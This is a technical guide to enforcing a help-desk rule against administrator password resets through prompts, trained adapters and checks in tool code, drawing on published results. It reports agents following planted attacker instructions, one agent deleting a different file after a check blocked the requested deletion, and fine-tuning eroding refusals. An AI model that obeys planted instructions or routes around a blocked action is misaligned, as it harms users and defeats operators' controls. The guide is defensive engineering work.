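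Suppose the original help-desk model refuses 95% of administrator resets with the rule in its prompt and 10% without it. If we count only two outcomes, refusing and resetting, the loss before training is:

0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.90) ≈ 1.99

If training raises the refusal rate to 90%, the loss falls to about 0.017, a reduction of more than 99%. But the trained model still carries out 10% of the forbidden resets, twice as many as the original model did with the prompt. Even a perfect copy would carry out 5%, because it would copy the original's mistakes.

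The training text should also suit the rule. Askell and colleagues took theirs from a large general collection, which works for a prompt about politeness because politeness affects most replies. The password rule changes very few replies, so an operator would need many examples about accounts.

In tests, context distillation reduced toxic output about as much as the prompt did. People who compared the two versions in conversation slightly preferred the prompted model, choosing it about 53% of the time.

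### Ghost Attention

Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes Ghost Attention, an early attempt to stop chat models from forgetting their system prompts. Drawing on context distillation, the researchers attached an instruction, such as "Act as Oscar Wilde", to every user message in a dialogue and collected the model's answers. They then deleted every copy of the instruction except the one in the first turn and trained the model on the result. The model learned to answer as if the user had just repeated the instruction. In Meta's example, the trained model's attention to the system message stayed strong for more of the dialogue.

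Ghost Attention addresses instruction drift but not deletion, because its training examples still begin with the instruction. If the runtime has removed the system prompt, the model has no instruction to attend to. Ghost Attention didn't eliminate drift either. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2-70B-chat, which belongs to the family Meta trained this way, followed its system prompt much less after eight rounds.

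### Making an adapter for the help desk

Retraining all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model takes far more memory than running it. *LoRA* (2021) describes a cheaper method that leaves the original weights frozen and trains a pair of small matrices alongside a large one:

W′ = W + BA

A weight matrix W of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096, together they have 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% as many. The file that holds these small matrices is called an adapter. An adapter doesn't have to slow the model down, because a program can add BA to W in advance.

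An operator could train the password rule into an adapter as follows:

1. Collect example conversations. They should include requests about administrator accounts, requests about ordinary accounts (or the model may learn to refuse every reset) and unrelated questions. Some should begin in the middle of an old reply, as a conversation does after a context shift.
2. Have the model answer them with the system prompt in place, and discard any answers that break the rule.
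3. Remove the system prompt from the examples and train the adapter to produce the same answers.
4. Convert the adapter to the runtime's format and load it. llama.cpp's server takes it through the `--lora` option, and Ollama through an `ADAPTER` line in a Modelfile.
5. Test the model without a system prompt, using the same compressed weights that the help desk runs.

Training on sampled answers is simpler than comparing all the probabilities, and with enough samples it minimises the same divergence. Discarding the bad answers means the adapter doesn't have to copy the original model's mistakes.

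A newer method has the model learn from its own attempts. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the model being trained answers without the prompt, and a frozen copy that has the prompt scores each token of the answer. If the help-desk model begins with "Sure, I'll reset that", the copy gives those words a low probability, and training makes them less likely. The method in the numbered steps would rarely correct that opening, because its examples contain only good answers.

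Ye and colleagues trained for 50 steps with 128 answers in each, a total of 6,400 answers of at most 512 tokens. Freezing the copy raised accuracy on medical questions to 56.8%, from 50.0% when the copy changed along with the model during training.

### How much of the prompt's effect survives

Ye and colleagues trained two prompts into models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One was an instruction to answer medical exam questions carefully, and the other gave guidance on judging whether a statement was offensive or hateful. The trained models did better without the prompt than the originals did with it. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, answered 66.4% of the medical questions correctly with the prompt before training and 76.3% without it afterward.

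This probably overstates what training achieves. The models trained on questions from the same collections as the test, and the reported scores average the three checkpoints that did best on that test. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same method and data but averaged the last three checkpoints. In seven of eight comparisons, the trained model without the prompt scored 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points lower than the original model with it. Where the prompt had a large effect, training still recovered most of it.

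The study also tested what happens when the prompt comes back. These are its results for the medical questions:

| Model | Original, no prompt | Original, with prompt | Trained, no prompt | Trained, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0% | 73.2% | 74.8% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8% | 79.2% | 77.1% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4% | 61.4% | 58.9% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.4% | 69.3% | 70.4% |

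Putting the prompt back lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 9.5 points, so an operator who keeps the system prompt to reinforce an adapter may get worse results than with the adapter alone. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the model to give the same answer with and without the prompt, which brought Llama-3.2-3B's score with the prompt to 75.3%. It would be sensible to test the help desk's adapter with all, part and none of the system prompt, since a long chat can produce all three cases.

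Neither prompt forbids anything; the one about hateful statements only tells the model how to classify text. The closest evidence for the password rule comes from *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, in which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained company policies into models that call tools. They varied how many nested conditions the model had to work through to get a task right.

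| Model and method | One level of conditions | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, policy in the prompt | 82% | 62% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, policy trained in | 80% | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, policy in the prompt | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, policy trained in | 99% | 90% | 85% |

Training greatly improved the model that could barely use the policy from its prompt, but slightly weakened the one that could already use it. So before training a model on a rule, an operator should measure how well it follows the rule from the prompt.

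The trained results in the table required 30,000 worked examples, eight H100 data-centre cards, and extra practice material that a language model wrote from the policy. With 1,000 worked examples, Qwen3-32B completed only 16% of the hardest tasks. The password rule has a single condition, so a few hundred good examples might be enough, but nobody appears to have published a test of this on a small model.

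Liu and colleagues also left a short policy number in the prompt to tell the model which policy to apply. A runtime that deletes the system prompt could delete that number too, so an operator with only one policy should train the model without one.

### What else the training changes

Small models can lose other abilities when they learn a new rule, and how much they lose depends partly on the training method. Ye and colleagues trained the prompt about hateful statements into Qwen2.5-3B and then tested the resulting models on medical questions. The model that had learned from its own attempts kept its original accuracy, while the one that had learned from ready-made answers lost about 4 points. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared two directions of the KL divergence. Students of two sizes trained with the direction that Askell and colleagues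 used became worse than the original models at following instructions.

But learning from its own attempts doesn't always protect a model. In *When Context Returns*, Llama-3.1-8B learned the medical prompt this way and became substantially worse at classifying hateful statements. Training it to answer consistently with and without the prompt preserved more of that ability.

Liu and colleagues found no clear loss in general instruction following. Qwen3-32B scored 44% on a standard test before training and between 43% and 47% afterwards. But it got worse at answering questions about its own policy, scoring 76% with the policy in the prompt, 59% after training with 1,000 worked examples, and 13% with 30,000. The trained model could follow a policy that it described poorly, whereas models in long chats can often recite a rule that they no longer follow. Asking it to state the policy would therefore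 be a poor test of whether the training had worked.

Prompts can have side effects too. In Askell and colleagues' tests, the prompt made the smaller models worse at programming but helped those with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

### Changing the rule, or applying it to some people only

An operator can change a system prompt in a minute, but a trained rule is harder to change and can interfere with new instructions. Liu and colleagues gave their trained Qwen3-32B a prompt that replaced part of the policy it had learned. At the hardest level, the model completed 53% of such tasks before training and at most 25% afterwards. When the prompt replaced the whole policy, the best result was 8%. If the help desk later decides that the night shift may reset administrator accounts, adding this to the prompt may have little effect while the adapter is loaded.

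Because LoRA doesn't change the original weights, the operator can at least unload the adapter and go back to using a prompt. Some researchers want to avoid a new training run each time the rule changes. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes a network that produces an adapter from a text, using less time and memory than context distillation. *Internalizer* (2026) shares most of such a network between base models, so moving it to a new model takes little work. Someone still has to train the network first, and a method that stores the contents of a document well may not store a prohibition as well.

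Separate adapters could also let rules differ between users or sites. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) trains an adapter for each skill and loads it when the agent needs that skill, leaving the written instructions out of the prompt. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) generates adapters on demand for any chosen set of safety policies. Using such adapters at the help desk would require software that identifies which employee is asking and which rules apply, and that software could just as well check the reset directly.

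### Later training can weaken a trained rule

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, though less than harmful data does. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this in two models small enough to run at home. The table shows how often each model answered harmful requests unsafely before and after training on harmless instructions.

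| Model | Training method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | All weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

More safety training beforehand didn't make the refusals last. After 10,000 extra safety examples, Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers on the test. Training all its weights on 100 harmless examples then raised the rate of unsafe answers to 59.6%, and using LoRA instead raised it to 11%.

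Guo and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of its original preference for refusing. This explains why the damage is easy to repair. Ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero in a model fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough for one fine-tuned on 5,000.

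These results concern hard norms, and whether a soft rule fades in the same way is untested. But a rule learned from a few hundred examples is unlikely to withstand further training better than the model's original safety training does. An operator who later trains the help desk model on old support tickets should include some refused administrator resets and repeat the tests afterwards.

Training the model to follow the password rule is fine-tuning, so it could also weaken the model's other refusals. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, 5,000 examples did more damage than 100, but even 100 raised the rate of unsafe answers from zero to 11% in one version of Llama with extra safety training and to 24.5% in the other. The operator should also test a few requests that the model ought to refuse for reasons unrelated to the password.

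### Checking the call outside the model

Even a well-trained adapter only makes the model more likely to follow the rule. If the help-desk model refuses 98% of administrator resets, the chance of at least one forbidden reset in 50 requests is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Better training can raise the 98%, but it can't guarantee that the model will always refuse.

A model can't reset a password by itself. It writes a tool call, which names the tool and the account, and an ordinary program carries out the call. That program can contain the rule:

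```python
def reset_password(account):
    record = directory.lookup(account)
    if record is None or record.is_admin is not False:
        return "Refused: this tool cannot reset administrator accounts."
    return directory.reset(record.id)
```

The condition allows a reset only if the company's directory confirms that the account isn't an administrator's. If the lookup finds nothing, or the field is empty, the program refuses. A condition that blocked only known administrators would let these cases through. The company can also give the help desk's own login no permission to reset administrator accounts, so that a bug in the code can't reset one.

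The program can also look up facts that the model lacks. If an employee asks for a new password for "mkhan" without mentioning that this is an administrator account, neither a prompt nor an adapter gives the model a reason to refuse. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents in situations like this, where they couldn't see the facts that decided whether an action was allowed. Each model broke the organisation's rules in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases. Adding general rules to the system prompt reduced violations for some models, but not consistently.

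In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a larger version of this approach. Their system uses a language model to turn a written policy into fixed rules, which ordinary code applies to every tool call. The system takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from what the agent says. The agent, Gemma 4 26B with its weights compressed to 4 bits, served simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and had the full policy in its system prompt throughout.

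| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, data-changing calls that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Airline, tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Shop, data-changing calls that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Shop, tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The differences in completed tasks could be due to chance. The high violation rates without the check come partly from a strict reading of the policy, which requires the customer to confirm every change separately. If one confirmation can cover several changes, the rates fall to 36.8% and 13.6%. Either way, having the policy in the prompt was far from enough to prevent violations by a model that fits on a good home machine.

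Two other runs were close to the situation this reference covers. In them, an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B kept trying to follow instructions that an attacker had planted in its data until the conversation exceeded its 131,000-token context window. The check blocked all 82 of the agent's attempts to change something.

A check enforces only the rules written into it. Of the 43 violations that got through, 42 involved a clause or tool the rules didn't cover. Converting the policy automatically also produced some broken rules. The instruction to identify the customer before doing anything became a rule that blocked every tool, including those for identifying customers. Yu and colleagues' system found and repaired or rejected such faults in 37% of the draft rules for the airline and 13% for the shop. An operator who writes a single rule by hand is less likely to run into this, but should still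 test that ordinary resets go through.

Some checks block too much legitimate work. To stop planted instructions, Yu and colleagues let agents act only on people, files and addresses that the user had named. In a simulated office chat program, where much of the normal work involves links and channels that the agent finds for itself, the share of tasks completed fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. The password rule should not have this problem, because the directory already lists the administrators.

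A second language model could replace fixed code in judging each call, but it would also make mistakes. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Qwen3-14B as a guard on 114 recorded agent runs. Even after improvements, it missed 18.75% of the runs with violations and blocked something in two thirds of those without. The second figure is rough because, judging from the percentages, only 18 runs were free of violations. On a different benchmark, the same guard had both error rates below 10%.

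### Rules that code can and cannot enforce

Code can enforce a rule if breaking it requires a tool call and the program can work out from reliable records whether the call is allowed. Many rules about accounts, payments and deletions qualify, but most rules about what a model writes do not.

| Rule | Can code enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Never reset an administrator's password | Yes, by looking up the account |
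| Make no more than three resets an hour | Yes, by counting them |
| Reset only after the employee confirms | Yes, if the employee presses a button that the model can't press |
| Never reveal internal server names | Partly, by searching replies for known names, though a description of a server would get through |
| Be friendly and brief | Length only |
| Be cautious about medical questions | No, because caution depends on what the question and the answer mean |

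One attack in Yu and colleagues' tests shows this limit. It was meant to make a travel assistant recommend a particular hotel. The assistant needed no tool to do that, so the check had nothing to block.

Tone is a good candidate for training. It affects nearly every reply, so there are plenty of examples to learn from, and an occasional lapse does little harm. Medical caution is harder because a single bad answer can do serious harm. An operator can train the model to be cautious, keep the rule in a pinned prompt and test the combination, but some risk will remain. If that risk is too high, the help desk can send medical questions to a person, although deciding which questions are medical again takes judgement.

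### One forbidden reset, three places for the rule

Suppose an employee has kept a help-desk chat open all day, the client has trimmed away the system prompt, and the employee now asks for a new password for "mkhan-admin".

If the rule was only in the prompt, the model will probably make the call, and the administrator's password changes.

With an adapter, the model will probably refuse if its training included conversations without a system prompt. It might still comply if the employee insists that the IT manager has approved the reset. If the account's name didn't indicate its role, the model would probably reset it.

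If the tool contains a check, the model may well make the call, but the program looks up the account and rejects it. The employee's arguments, the size of the context window, and the runtime version don't affect the result.

| | Prompt | Adapter | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt deleted | Reset likely | Refusal likely | Refusal |
| Employee claims to have permission | Reset possible | Reset possible | Refusal |
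| Account name hides its role | Reset likely | Reset likely | Refusal |
| Model fine-tuned on other data | Rule may weaken | Rule may weaken | No effect |
| Operator wants to change the rule | Edit a sentence | Retrain or unload the adapter | Edit a line of code |

The refusal message also puts the rule back into the conversation as the newest text in the window, so the model can explain to the employee why the reset failed. But after a refusal, a model may look for another way to finish the task. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, the check stopped an agent from deleting the file the user had asked it to delete, and the agent deleted a different file instead. Any other help desk tools that could open an administrator account, such as one for changing a recovery address, need the same check.
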